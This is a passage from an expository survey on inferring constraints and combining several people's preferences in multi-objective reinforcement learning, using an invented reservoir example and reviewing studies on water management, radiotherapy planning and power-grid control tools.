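Sometimes the only evidence of a limit is a record of operators who stayed within it. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, infer a policy from such records without knowing the threshold. They rely on a theorem that links each constrained problem to a weighted sum with the right weight on the constrained quantity. For the reservoir, that weight is 1, so supply and safety count equally.

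Their system treats each limited cost as one more objective and trains a preference-conditioned policy on logged data. It then infers the weights from the recorded actions, much as Hwang and colleagues did for their household robot. The result is a range of plausible weights with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For a limited objective, the system uses the average of the highest share $\alpha$ of that range:

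$$b = \mu + \sigma\,\frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\big)}{\alpha}$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. If the safety weight has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, $\alpha = 0.1$ raises it to 0.68, or 0.57 after all the weights are rescaled to sum to one. More demonstrations narrow the range and reduce the extra caution.

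Lin and colleagues tested six hidden thresholds on each of several simulated robot tasks. They report few violations and results close to those of a method that knew the thresholds. Behaviour was fairly safe even with 16 recorded steps, and a smaller $\alpha$ reduced the remaining violations. A second version, built on a different training algorithm, did poorly on these tasks.

The agent still follows a weight in the end. At equal weights, plans A and C tie, as does every mixture of them, but only some mixtures keep the average cost at 50 or below. If the river's inflow changes, the same weight may also lead to a higher cost, whereas a threshold would stay the same.

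When records come from several operators, they may avoid something out of taste or because it is forbidden. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, separate the two with a method called MOCI. It sorts the recorded paths into types of expert, estimates weights for each type, and looks for places forbidden to all types. MOCI marks a place as forbidden if no expert entered it and a ban would make the recorded paths clearly more likely. For example, if people who like grass and people who like rocks both walk around a spot that would have shortened their way, a shared ban is a good explanation.

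On a simulated five-by-five grid with two types of expert and forbidden water, MOCI's map of forbidden cells had a mean squared error of 0.027. Two older methods that assume a single type of expert had errors of 0.25 and 0.36. If each cell is either forbidden or allowed, an error of 0.027 means less than one wrong cell in 25.

Grouping the experts by type explains little of this advantage. When Shah and colleagues limited MOCI to one type, its error averaged 0.027 over 50 repetitions, compared with 0.023 for two types, and both standard deviations were above 0.03. MOCI also wrongly marks unvisited cells as forbidden. At a dam, it might ban a water level that no operator has ever needed. It can't recover a limit that experts occasionally break, because a single visit permanently marks a cell as allowed.

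### Safety that a crowd agrees on

Lin and Brown start from comparisons made by many people who want different things but avoid the same dangers. A single reward fitted to all the comparisons captures the shared dislike of danger, but also the goals of whoever answered most often. An engineer who adds this reward to a new task must find a weight that keeps the agent safe without making it pursue those old goals.

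An alternative is to learn behaviours from people's preferences. A network uses each person's answers to infer what type of user they are, and a policy learns to act as each type would like. For a new task, a second policy is trained only on the task reward, but it can act only by choosing among the learned behaviours. If all of these are safe, combinations of them should be too.

The test covered six simulated robot environments with scripted users. The two versions of the method reduced the average safety cost to 2 and 3 per cent of that of an agent trained on the task alone. They earned 92 and 93 per cent of the reward of an agent given the safety rule. Adding the learned reward to the task reward at equal weight reduced the safety cost to 5 per cent and earned 82 per cent of the reward. When one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the new method's averages changed by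 less than 2 percentage points, while those of the combined reward worsened by at least 10.

The averages obscure a weak result in an environment called Reach, where one version still had 17 per cent of the task-only agent's cost. The method also has no threshold that an authority could tighten, and a danger that the whole crowd overlooks would remain in the learned behaviours.

### Asking for the reason

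A person who prefers one clip of an agent's behaviour to another may like it better or may think the other is dangerous. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for distinguishing these reasons. In its car-racing task, the program first learns a simulator from 600 recorded drives. A person then drives in the simulator for about five minutes, including onto the grass, which counts as unsafe. Afterwards, the person watches pairs of clips, says whether each clip is safe, and gives a preference only if both are.

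If only one clip is safe, the program trains the reward model to be certain that the person prefers it. If both are safe, it aims for 75 per cent certainty. In the Bradley-Terry model, 75 per cent corresponds to a score difference of 1.1, but no finite difference gives 100 per cent, so training keeps pushing the scores of safe and unsafe clips apart.

With 500 questions, asking for reasons as well as preferences took 66 minutes, compared with about 60 for preferences alone. In ten test drives, the car trained with reasons spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained without them. It also slowed down for bends, and its overall score was significantly lower than that of the best version trained without reasons.

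Kazantzidis and colleagues claim to prove that reasons make the reward model prioritise safety. Their argument shows that safety answers influence the model more, which is weaker than setting a limit. Safety and speed still add up to one score, so enough extra speed could outweigh a moment on the grass. The basic version also treats two unsafe clips as equal, so for a dam it would count a wet footpath and a flooded village as the same.

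### When the limit is only an estimate

Agents can exploit errors in a learned limit just as they can in a learned reward. When PbCRL used only the labels collected beforehand, its robots exceeded the limit on both tasks that Li and colleagues tested, reaching 22.70 against a limit of 20 and 37.48 against a limit of 35. Adding the 2,000 labels from the agent's own behaviour brought both results below their limits.

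The error rates of these learned limits would be alarming in a system that controlled a dam. PbCRL's cost model was wrong 13 to 20 per cent of the time on the three navigation tasks. With two types of expert, MOCI missed 4.5 per cent of the forbidden cells and wrongly banned 2.1 per cent of the allowed ones. A cost model's accuracy is also a poor guide to safety. On the Button task, the Bradley-Terry model was right slightly more often than PbCRL's (82 per cent against 80), but its robots still exceeded the limit by 27 per cent.

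These figures assume correct answers. With 10 per cent of the labels wrong, PbCRL's learned costs on Goal were more than twice as far from the true costs as they were with correct labels. The racing car coped with errors in up to 10 per cent of the answers about unsafe clips, but it no longer drove safely above 15 per cent. In the crowd study, random errors made the agents less safe while their task reward stayed about the same, so an operator who monitored only reward would not notice the problem.

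Supporters of learned limits reply that written ones also miss cases. Li and colleagues point out that even dedicated engineering cannot practically cover every safety requirement. A rule that caps the lake's level, for example, may not allow for a jammed gate. This is a good reason to add learned limits, but a weak reason to replace written ones. Engineers can read a written rule and look for its gaps, whereas a learned limit may depend on a cue that nobody noticed. The racing car tolerated a new colour for either the road or the grass, but did much worse when both changed.

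The reservoir system should therefore keep its written limits and use learned limits only to add restrictions. A mistake in a learned limit could then never permit something that the written rules forbid, but it could still make the system useless. On the Button task, an older method in the PbCRL comparison learned a limit so strict that its robot had a cost of 4.26, when 40 was allowed, and earned a negative reward. The operator needs a way to suspend a learned restriction in such cases.

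Before relying on either kind of limit, the authority should test the finished policy on many simulated years. If 300 independent years pass without a violation, the authority can be 95 per cent confident that the yearly chance of one is below about 1 per cent, provided the simulator represents storms accurately. Showing with the same confidence that the chance is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 such years.

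## Combining the preferences of several people

The people affected by a dam want different things from it. Suppose ten people compare the reservoir plans. Six live in the valley and put a weight of 0.8 on flood safety, so they rank the plans A, B, D, C. The other four are farmers who put a weight of 0.2 on safety and rank the plans C, B, D, A. Even if the preference module estimates every weight correctly, those weights don't determine which plan the dam should follow.

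### Pooling is already a voting rule

Developers of language models usually put everyone's comparisons into one dataset and fit a single reward model to it. The fitting procedure combines the preferences in a particular way, so this approach is not neutral.

Suppose each of the ten people compares every pair of plans once, without mistakes. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model then scores the plans so that each plan's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the model ranks the plans by how many comparisons they won. This is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. Adikari and colleagues note that earlier researchers found this link and saw little normative justification for the rule.

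| Plan | Wins among all four plans | Wins without plan D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 12 |
| B | 20 | 10 |
| C | 12 | 8 |
| D | 10 | – |

Including plan D in the questions moves first place from plan A to plan B. Nobody would choose D, which B dominates, so whoever selects the clips can change the result without anyone noticing. The residents could also get plan A by falsely ranking D above B, which would give A 18 wins, D 16 and B 14. The result also depends on how many answers each person gives. If D is left out and each farmer answers every question twice, C wins.

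Large groups usually supply the most answers. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* describes how this lets majority groups dominate the learned reward, and proposes learning the different preferences separately.

### How consistency turns into influence

An engineer could instead learn one reward per person and add them up. In the Bradley-Terry model, a person who picks one option with probability $p$ contributes a reward difference of

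$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A resident who picks plan A over plan C 90 per cent of the time contributes 2.20 in favour of A. A farmer who picks C 60 per cent of the time contributes 0.41 in favour of C. It takes six such farmers to outweigh the resident.

The resident may care more about the choice than the farmer does, or may read the tables more carefully. The model learns the real difference between the plans divided by the noise $s$, so both people could see a gap of 30 points, with $s$ at about 14 for the resident and 74 for the farmer. The answers to this question alone can't show which explanation is right. Someone who picks A every time has even more influence, because the learned difference keeps growing as long as training continues. Pooling the answers has a weaker version of the same problem, since it would take four of these farmers to balance the resident.

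Scaling everyone's rewards to the same range would remove the effect of how consistently each person answers. But a person who barely cares would then count as much as one whose house would flood. MORAL's rescaling of learned rewards has a similar drawback. It may help to also ask everyone some factual questions, such as which of two plans supplies more water. If the resident and the farmer make equally few mistakes on these questions, the farmer's wavering between A and C probably reflects a weaker preference.

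### Sums, the worst-off and the Gini rule

Suppose now that the residents care only about safety and the farmers only about supply. A plan's two scores are then also the two groups' scores. Let $u_j$ be the score for group $j$, and let $u_{(1)} \le \dots \le u_{(n)}$ be the same scores sorted from the worst-off group up. Three common rules are the sum, the score of the worst-off group, and *generalised Gini welfare*:

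$$\sum_j u_j, \qquad \min_j u_j, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i\,u_{(i)} \;\;\text{with}\;\; \alpha_1 > \dots > \alpha_n > 0$$

The Gini rule is a weighted sum of people's scores that gives the largest weight to whoever is worst off. A fourth rule, Nash welfare, multiplies the scores.

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 115 | 105 | 115 |
| Worst-off group | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Gini with weights 2/3 and 1/3 | 45 | 51.7 | 45 |
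| Nash welfare | 1,900 | 2,750 | 1,900 |

In *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a fair solution must be Pareto-optimal, treat identical people alike, and satisfy the Pigou-Dalton principle, which favours a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one. The sum does not satisfy the Pigou-Dalton principle, because moving ten points from one group to another leaves it unchanged. The worst-off rule is max-min applied to people, so it also leaves ties between plans with the same lowest score. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) suggests breaking these ties by comparing the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on.

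The Gini rule passes all three tests, but someone has to set its weights. Plan B wins only if the weight on the worst-off group is above 4/7 (about 0.57). Training is also harder than with a weighted sum. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for logged data.

*Lorenz dominance* avoids setting the weights. It compares running totals from the worst-off group upwards:

$$L_k = u_{(1)} + \dots + u_{(k)}$$

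One plan Lorenz-dominates another if none of its totals is lower and at least one is higher. Plan A's totals are 20 and 115, and plan B's are 50 and 105, so neither dominates the other. Another plan almost empties the lake and scores 100 for safety and 10 for supply. It is on the Pareto front because no other plan is as safe, but its totals of 10 and 110 are both below A's, so A Lorenz-dominates it.

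*Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) explains that a Gini score is a weighted sum of these running totals. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, for example, the score is a third of $L_1$ plus a third of $L_2$. A plan that Lorenz-dominates another therefore scores higher under every choice of Gini weights.

In *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026) used Lorenz dominance to search for fair transport plans in Xi'an and Amsterdam. They also defined a version that lets planners adjust how much equality they want. They report better results than common multi-objective methods, particularly with many objectives.

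### What the fairness rules take for granted

All of these rules need scores that are comparable between people, and learned rewards don't provide them. As with learned costs, adding 40 to all of the farmers' scores changes none of their predicted answers. It also doesn't change how the sum ranks the plans, but the worst-off rule would switch from plan B to plan A, because the lower of the two scores would be 60 under A and 55 under B. The authority has to define a common zero and a common unit first, perhaps in terms of physical harm or lost income.

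The result also depends on whether the rule counts groups or people. With three residents, one farmer and Gini weights that halve at each step, plan A scores 55 and plan B 52.3. The same rule protected the farmers when they counted as one of two groups, but when each person counts separately, the residents' greater number puts plan A ahead.

The coin toss between plans A and C gives each group an average of 57.5, so it Lorenz-dominates all the single plans. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that one must judge fairness by each group's average, because maximising the average welfare of single runs cannot guarantee fairness. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does maximise the average welfare of single runs. Judging by each group's average makes sense if the authority tosses the coin every year, because good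 and bad years may even out for both groups, but not if one toss decides how the dam runs for decades.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem that people often cite as proof that no fair combination exists. It covers rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. No such rule can handle every possible set of rankings and also meet these conditions:

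- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person always gets their way.

The Borda count breaks the second condition because adding plan D reversed the order of A and B. A system that works only from rankings will always have some fault of this kind, unless people's preferences are similar in structure.

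Majority voting produces a consistent ranking of the plans if the number of people is odd and everyone judges the plans by a weighted sum of safety and supply. For any two plans, the preference flips at no more than one safety weight, so the person with the median weight is always in the majority. The group's ranking is therefore the same as that person's. For example, if the safety weights are 0.3, 0.4, 0.55, 0.7 and 0.9, the group would choose plan A, as would the person with weight 0.55. This result does not hold in general with three objectives, or if some people use a different combining rule.

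Arrow's theorem also doesn't apply to scores that are comparable between people, and adding up such scores meets all three conditions. But Amartya Sen later showed that knowing how strong each person's preferences are doesn't help unless their strength can also be compared between people. Bradley-Terry rewards alone therefore don't avoid the theorem. Somebody still has to judge how many of a resident's points equal ten of a farmer's, because the comparisons used to fit the rewards don't show this.

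### One reward model per teacher

LEMUR, the system by Adikari and colleagues, postpones the judgement. It works in four steps:

1. The agent explores without any reward and seeks out unfamiliar states, which produces 50,000 to 100,000 steps of varied behaviour.
2. Each teacher compares pairs of 50-step clips from this record. A separate reward model learns from each teacher's answers alone.
3. The program uses the updated models to relabel all stored experience, so that every step has one reward per teacher.
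4. Six policies train on different weightings of the teachers and share their experience. The program then goes back to step 2 for more comparisons.

The weights in step 4 say how much each teacher counts, and nobody learns them from feedback.

Two design choices make LEMUR less realistic. All the clips come from the initial exploration, so the teachers never judge the trained agent's behavior, where errors in a learned reward tend to appear. The program is also given each scripted teacher's true weights on the underlying objectives and queries the teacher under similar weights. In a test without this information and with ordinary reward models, LEMUR still found good compromises, but its results were somewhat worse and varied more.

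The team tested LEMUR on four simulated tasks (landing a spacecraft, hopping, running and closing a drawer), each with two scripted teachers, and compared it with five other methods. One pooled all the comparisons into a single reward model, and another averaged the teachers' separately learned rewards. The other three were MORAL, Pb-MORL and a method with a built-in fairness rule. An agent trained on the teachers' true rewards served as a reference.

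The pooling and averaging agents barely improved during training, while LEMUR came closest to the reference. Adikari and colleagues conclude that combining conflicting rewards into one number harms performance. But the running task makes other explanations hard to rule out, because its two teachers disagreed only mildly. One weighted speed at 0.6 and low effort at 0.4, and the other did the reverse. Averaging them gives an ordinary task with equal weights, which a single agent should be able to learn. LEMUR's results fell most when its policies could no longer share experience, so having six policies that learn from each other may explain much of its lead.

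The hopping task was the only one where LEMUR's hypervolume was clearly better than that of Pb-MORL, which also had six policies. The table shows averages and standard deviations over five training runs.

| Task | LEMUR | Pb-MORL |
|---|---|---|
| Landing | 11,000 ± 350 | 10,900 ± 570 |
| Hopping | 3.67 ± 0.28 million | 2.27 ± 0.03 million |
| Running | 48.6 ± 1.3 million | 49.0 ± 1.2 million |
| Closing a drawer | 2.40 ± 0.97 million | 3.03 ± 2.25 million |

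### Scoring each teacher by their best policy

In the main comparison, each teacher's score came from whichever policy served that teacher best. This favours methods that produce many policies. For the reservoir, a method that offers plans A and C would score 95 for both the residents and the farmers, while one that offers only plan B would score 55 for the residents and 50 for the farmers. But the dam can be run on only one plan at a time, and either A or C would leave one group with 20.

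A better measure is how well one policy serves everybody. Adikari and colleagues calculated the generalised Gini welfare of the best single compromise policy on the running task, where LEMUR scored 4,886 and Pb-MORL scored 3,313. This result supports the method more than the hypervolumes do, but it covers only one task and leaves out the pooling and averaging agents.

They also varied the number of queries on the running task from 260 to 5,200 per teacher. More queries gave better results, but 260 were enough for adequate policies. In a separate test, two human teachers each answered 200 queries in under half an hour. At that pace, 260 queries would take a person up to 40 minutes, and 5,200 would take up to 13 hours.

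The teachers in this test were authors of the study. One asked for fast running and the other for calm movement, and a policy trained on both sets of answers balanced the two. Earlier studies also used their authors as teachers. The test shows that LEMUR can learn from human answers, but it is little evidence of how well LEMUR would learn from farmers and valley residents, who don't know how the method works and have something to lose.

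### Fixing the welfare rule in advance

Siddique, Sinha and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choose the combining rule before training. In their method, FPbRL, teachers judge which behaviour has the higher welfare instead of the higher reward. The method learns a vector of rewards from these answers and trains a policy to maximise a welfare function. They tested it with artificial teachers that were short-sighted or gave distorted answers, and report a good balance between efficiency and equality.

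The fairness in FPbRL is between objectives. This is fair to people only if each objective represents the interests of one person or group, as in the example where safety represents the residents' interests and supply represents the farmers'. If both groups care about both objectives, a policy can balance safety and supply and still suit one group much better.

FPbRL did poorly in the LEMUR comparison, with hypervolumes of 0.07 million on hopping and 0.77 million on running, partly because it produces one policy and hypervolume is higher for a varied set. Its training algorithm, PPO, also matters. The team kept PPO for FPbRL on these tasks, and their own tests showed that LEMUR also learns far more slowly with it. In another test, they trained LEMUR's policies to maximise generalised Gini welfare and got results comparable to those with weighted sums, so a fixed welfare rule is not necessarily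 a handicap.

### Sorting people into groups

A system can also group people who want similar things. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) ask each person which of two behaviours is better on each value, such as safety or comfort, and which one they prefer overall. The answers about single values train one set of scores for everybody. The overall preferences then determine the weight of each value.

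The program alternates between assigning each person to the group whose weights best predict their answers and adjusting the scores and weights to fit the answers better. At the same time, it trains a preference-conditioned policy, which produces one behaviour per group. Because everyone shares the same scores, a careful person and a careless one with the same priorities should end up with the same weights. This reduces the consistency effect, but it requires people to agree closely on what each value means, and farmers and residents, for example, may disagree about what counts as a safe water level.

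The tests used simulated people in two small worlds. In one, 15 firefighters balanced professional practice against saving lives at any cost. The groups' weights predicted 96.8 per cent of their preferences, and Pb-MORL predicted 92.2 per cent. In the other, 28 people wanted a car to arrive quickly, drive safely and avoid bumps. There, the groups' weights predicted 90.8 per cent and Pb-MORL 89.0 per cent.

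The 28 people had 14 different sets of weights, and the program put them into four to six groups. Average accuracy can hide a person who fits none of these groups. If the program predicted 94 per cent of the answers from 27 people and 5 per cent of those from the other person, average accuracy would still be 90.8 per cent. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also report that results varied between runs, and that two groups with different priorities sometimes got the same policy.

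### Who chooses the policy that runs

A separate policy for each group is useful for household robots, which can behave differently in different homes, but a reservoir needs one policy for everybody. Averaging the parameters of the groups' finished policies is not a good way to get one. When Adikari and colleagues tried this on the running task, the policy halfway between the two teachers' policies scored 820 and 498, while a policy a fifth of the way from one to the other scored 2,332 and 1,485.

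Someone must therefore choose a compromise between people's preferences, and the methods differ mainly in when. With pooling, an engineer makes the choice by deciding who answers and which clips they see. With FPbRL, someone makes it by setting the welfare function. With LEMUR, the choice comes last, and Adikari and colleagues explicitly leave open which compromise is fair. If nobody is responsible for that decision, an engineer will probably pick the policy with equal weights. When the rewards are learned, equal weights may favour whoever answered most consistently.

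For a public dam, the decision belongs to a body that answers to both the residents and the farmers, such as an elected council. The engineers should show the council how each policy would affect each group, including in the worst years, and include balanced plans like B. The council should agree on its voting or welfare rule before it sees the plans, because afterwards each group can argue for whichever rule selects the plan it prefers.

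## Use in reservoirs, radiotherapy and power grids

The reservoir with four plans is a made-up example, but researchers have tried parts of the method on a real lake, on models of two rivers, on past cancer cases and in a power grid's control room. None of these projects combines a preference module with a trained policy in live use, and the one tool that operators work with uses no reinforcement learning.

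### Lake Como

A dam controls the outflow of Lake Como in northern Italy, and human operators decide how much water to release. Staffa (2022), in *Real-time management of water reservoirs with deterministic and ensemble forecasts*, names two main objectives: to supply the farmers and hydropower plants downstream, and to keep the lake from flooding its shores, especially in the city of Como.

In *Integrating Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Direct Policy Search*, Giuliani and Castelletti (2024) applied inverse reinforcement learning to historical records to infer how the operators had balanced the two objectives. They then computed the best release policy for that trade-off and used it to simulate the lake. They report that the simulation closely followed the lake's real behaviour. The aim was to model the operators rather than replace them. In *Inferring human preferences in multisector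 systems via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Giuliani and Castelletti (2024) note that most global hydrological models use fixed rules for dams that distinguish only between irrigation dams and all others.

In *Dealing with multiple experts and non-stationarity in inverse reinforcement learning*, an earlier study that included the same lake, Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues (2021) estimate weights from records without a simulator. They first fit a policy that imitates the operator, then use the same records to estimate how small changes to that policy would affect each objective. If the policy is the best one for some set of weights, no small change can improve the weighted sum, so the weighted gains and losses must cancel. Suppose that keeping the invented reservoir slightly lower would increase safety by 2 points and reduce supply by 3. With a safety weight of $w$ and a supply weight of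 $1-w$, these changes cancel when $2w = 3(1-w)$, so $w = 0.6$.

### What operators wanted and what they could do

This calculation assumes that the operator was free to keep the lake lower. If a legal minimum level prevented this, the true weight could be anything from 0.6 upwards. Likmeta and colleagues also assume that the operator's policy is optimal, and, as is usual with demonstrations, more than one set of weights may explain the same behaviour. Their work on Lake Como allows for the possibility that the operator's aims changed during the period on record.

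Operators are also limited by what they know. *Reinforcement Learning of Multi Timescale Forecast Information for Designing Operating Policies* (2025) compared policies for Lake Como with and without short-term to seasonal forecasts. The policies with forecasts had an 18 per cent higher hypervolume, which means they gave operators a better set of trade-offs to choose from.

A module that doesn't account for this can get the weights wrong. Suppose that, for the invented reservoir, forecasts make possible a new plan that keeps the lake full and lowers it just before a storm. The new plan scores 60 for safety and 90 for supply. An operator with a safety weight of 0.55 would choose it over plan A (95 and 20), by 73.5 points to 61.25. Years ago, before there were forecasts, the same operator ran plan A. If the module counts the new plan among the options available then, it will infer a safety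 weight above 0.67, because A scores higher than the new plan only above that weight. It will keep recommending A, although the operator would now choose the new plan.

Past operation shows what operators wanted only among the options they had and knew about. A simulation can closely reproduce the past and still have the wrong weight, because an operator with a weight of 0.55 and no forecasts would run plan A, and so would one with a weight of 0.7 and good forecasts. Only the first would switch plans when better forecasts arrive. The module should reconstruct what was possible and known on each day, and engineers should then ask the operators about some of the ambiguous cases.

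### The Nile and the Susquehanna

No single operator runs the Nile, and negotiations between Egypt, Sudan and Ethiopia over its water have stalled. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management*, Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues (2025) simulated four of the river's dams. Each month for 20 simulated years, an agent decides how much water each dam releases. The objectives are to limit irrigation shortfalls in Egypt and in Sudan, to keep the water at Egypt's High Aswan Dam high enough to generate power, and to produce electricity at Ethiopia's new dam. None of the objectives covers floods, although Sudan sees flood control as a possible benefit of the Ethiopian dam.

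They compared three general multi-objective algorithms with EMODPS (evolutionary multi-objective direct policy search), a method that water researchers have used for about a decade. EMODPS represents a release policy as a list of numbers, simulates the policy from start to finish and scores it on each objective. It favours undominated policies, varies their numbers and repeats the process. Because it never adds the scores together, it can keep a balanced policy such as plan B.

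Of the general algorithms, GPI-LS trains policies for selected weightings of the objectives. PCN trains one network that takes the desired return on each objective as input and picks the action most likely to achieve it. CAPQL trains a policy that takes the preferences as input, and rewards it for varying its actions. In the first comparison, GPI-LS reached 68 per cent of EMODPS's hypervolume, PCN 10 per cent and CAPQL 1 per cent.

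A year later, *MORL4Water* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) made a fuller comparison, giving every method 48 hours of training and adding the Susquehanna River in the eastern United States. Operators of a dam there have to balance six objectives: recreation, river ecology, hydropower revenue, and water for Baltimore, for Chester and for a nuclear plant.

| Method | Hypervolume, Nile (4 objectives) | Hypervolume, Susquehanna (6 objectives) | Policies found, Nile |
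|---|---|---|---|
| EMODPS | 100% | 100% | 845 |
| GPI-LS | 90% | 18% | 28 |
| PCN | 28% | 0.2% | 52 |
| CAPQL | 20% | 3% | 31 |

The figures for the Susquehanna look worse than they are, because hypervolume multiplies the objectives together. If every outcome were three quarters as far from the reference point on each of six objectives, the hypervolume would be $0.75^6$, or 18 per cent, of its original value. Losing a quarter on every objective would still be serious for a city's water supply. On the Nile, a hypervolume of 90 per cent corresponds to about 97 per cent of the distance from the reference point on each of four objectives.

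On the Susquehanna, CAPQL had an expected utility of 989 against 1,012 for EMODPS, even though its hypervolume was only 3 per cent as large. CAPQL did well on five objectives and badly on recreation, but expected utility is an average over many weightings, so one neglected objective barely lowers it. Reed and Lau (2025), in *Exploiting multi-objective reinforcement learning and explainable artificial intelligence*, make a similar criticism about plans for six water utilities in North Carolina, where a single average hides how each utility fares over time. For the same reason, each government on the Nile would need to see its own results.

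Osika and colleagues suggest that 28 policies may be easier for people to choose from than several hundred. This advantage is small because a program can thin out a large set afterwards. GPI-LS also assumes a weighted sum of the objectives, so its short list may lack balanced policies. Neither study infers anyone's preferences, and the three governments would still have to agree on one policy from the list.

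### Planning radiotherapy

In brachytherapy, clinicians place a radioactive source inside the body, close to the tumour. For cervical cancer, they want a high dose to the tumour and low doses to five healthy regions, including the bladder. They have little time to search for a good plan, because the patient may be under anaesthesia.

*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents Active-MoSH, a tool to help with this search. Active-MoSH is not reinforcement learning, because it selects a treatment plan rather than training a policy for a series of decisions, but its preference module could be used for either task.

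The clinician gives each objective a soft target and a hard bound. For example, the radiation should cover more than 95 per cent of the tumour and must cover more than 90 per cent. The bladder dose should stay below 513 centigrays and must stay below 601. The search then goes through these steps:

1. The program shows a few plans.
2. The clinician moves one target or bound, perhaps lowering the target for coverage after seeing how much it adds to the bladder dose.
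3. The program ranks the plans by how close they are to the moved bound, treats this ranking as the clinician's preference, and updates its belief about the weights. It also treats the new number as a rough indication of the bound that the clinician really wants.
4. It picks new plans to show, and the process repeats.

A second component checks for options the clinician may have overlooked. It relaxes one hard bound slightly and looks for a plan that does better on another objective. This is useful when the bound was the clinician's own guess, but a limit from a safety guideline should stay fixed.

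One expert tested the tool on the records of three past patients, with 30 minutes to find a plan (planning by hand usually takes 30 to 60 minutes). Chen and colleagues divided each normalised score by that of the plan clinicians had approved and averaged the six ratios. Active-MoSH averaged 1.11, and the three versions in which the expert ranked or compared plans averaged 0.80 to 0.82. For one patient, the expert used Active-MoSH to find a plan with 96.0 per cent coverage and a bladder dose of 436.2 centigrays, better on both measures than the approved plan (95.6 per cent and 457.8 centigrays). The best plan the expert found with pairwise comparisons had 89.0 per cent coverage and a dose of 556.3 centigrays.

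The gap is large, and it fits the earlier argument that weights alone cannot express a limit, since ranking plans gave the expert no direct way to state one. But the result comes from one expert and three cases, and no patient received the new plans. A plan that scores 1.11 could also still be unsafe, because in an average of ratios, gains for some organs can offset an overdose to another.

In a separate test, 21 online workers used the same methods to choose magazine covers. They trusted Active-MoSH with its second component more than the alternatives but found it more tiring, rating its mental effort at 3.75 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for pairwise comparisons. The second component also helped people stop sooner after a good image appeared. This measure of confidence does not cover people who stop before seeing any good option, which would be the dangerous mistake in a hospital.

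### Tools for grid operators

Power grid operators have to keep lines from overloading, because one overload can set off a chain of failures that ends in a blackout. They can often relieve a line by changing how the lines connect at a substation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI tools in a power grid control room. It proposes plans to prevent overloads during the next 24 hours, and its objectives concern the security of the grid and the complexity of the plan.

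GridOptions uses *quality-diversity optimisation* instead of reinforcement learning. This kind of method sorts candidate plans by type and keeps the best of each type. For the reservoir, one could sort the plans by lake level, with A in the low group, B and D in the middle and C in the full group. The method would keep A, B and C, even though no weights select B. GridOptions shows the advantages and disadvantages of each plan without merging the objectives into one score, and the operator picks a plan and carries it out. The tool is in live use, but Leyli-abadi and colleagues do not measure whether it improves decisions, and they say it still needs estimates of its own uncertainty and reliability.

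Their framework comes from AI4REALNET, a European project on power grids, railways and air traffic. The project distinguishes three levels of human control:

- **Full human control with AI assistance.** The program gathers information and may suggest options, but only a person acts. GridOptions works this way.
- **Joint decision-making.** The person and the program can both observe, decide and act, and each can learn from the other.
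- **Full AI control.** The program carries out simple, well-understood functions by itself. The operator coordinates them and can take over if something fails.

The project uses reinforcement learning for some tasks. In *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility*, Mussi, Losapio and colleagues (2024) set out plans for inverse reinforcement learning and for agents that divide work among themselves or into levels. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, an EU summary of the project's work up to September 2025, lists such agents for grids and railways, along with research on multi-objective reinforcement learning. The team used evolutionary optimisation to divide up airspace. An agent that learned by imitation outperformed deep reinforcement learning baselines. The project uses simulators to train and evaluate its agents.

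Other tests of multi-objective reinforcement learning on grids are small. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), agents controlled a simulated grid with five connection points. With half the usual training, multi-objective policies kept the grid running 22 per cent longer than single-objective ones, but the researchers caution that such a small grid doesn't reflect the complexity of a real one. A related study, *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), includes an objective that reduces how often operators have to reconfigure the grid in a day.

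### Acting when the weights are uncertain

Records, bounds and comparisons all leave a range of plausible weights. A preference module can present another question, refer the decision to a person, or choose a plan that is acceptable across the whole range. It should first remove every plan that breaks a written limit and check whether the best remaining plan changes within the range. For example, if the safety weight could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.9 and plan A is best throughout, the module can choose plan A without consulting anyone.

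If the weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the choice of plan depends on it. The table gives the weighted sums. The last column gives each plan's sum as a percentage of the best plan's sum at the same weight, and shows the lowest percentage over the range.

| Plan | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.6 | Lowest share of the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 57.5 | 65 | 77% |
| B | 52 | 52.5 | 53 | 80% |
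| C | 65 | 57.5 | 50 | 77% |
| D | 47 | 47.5 | 48 | 72% |

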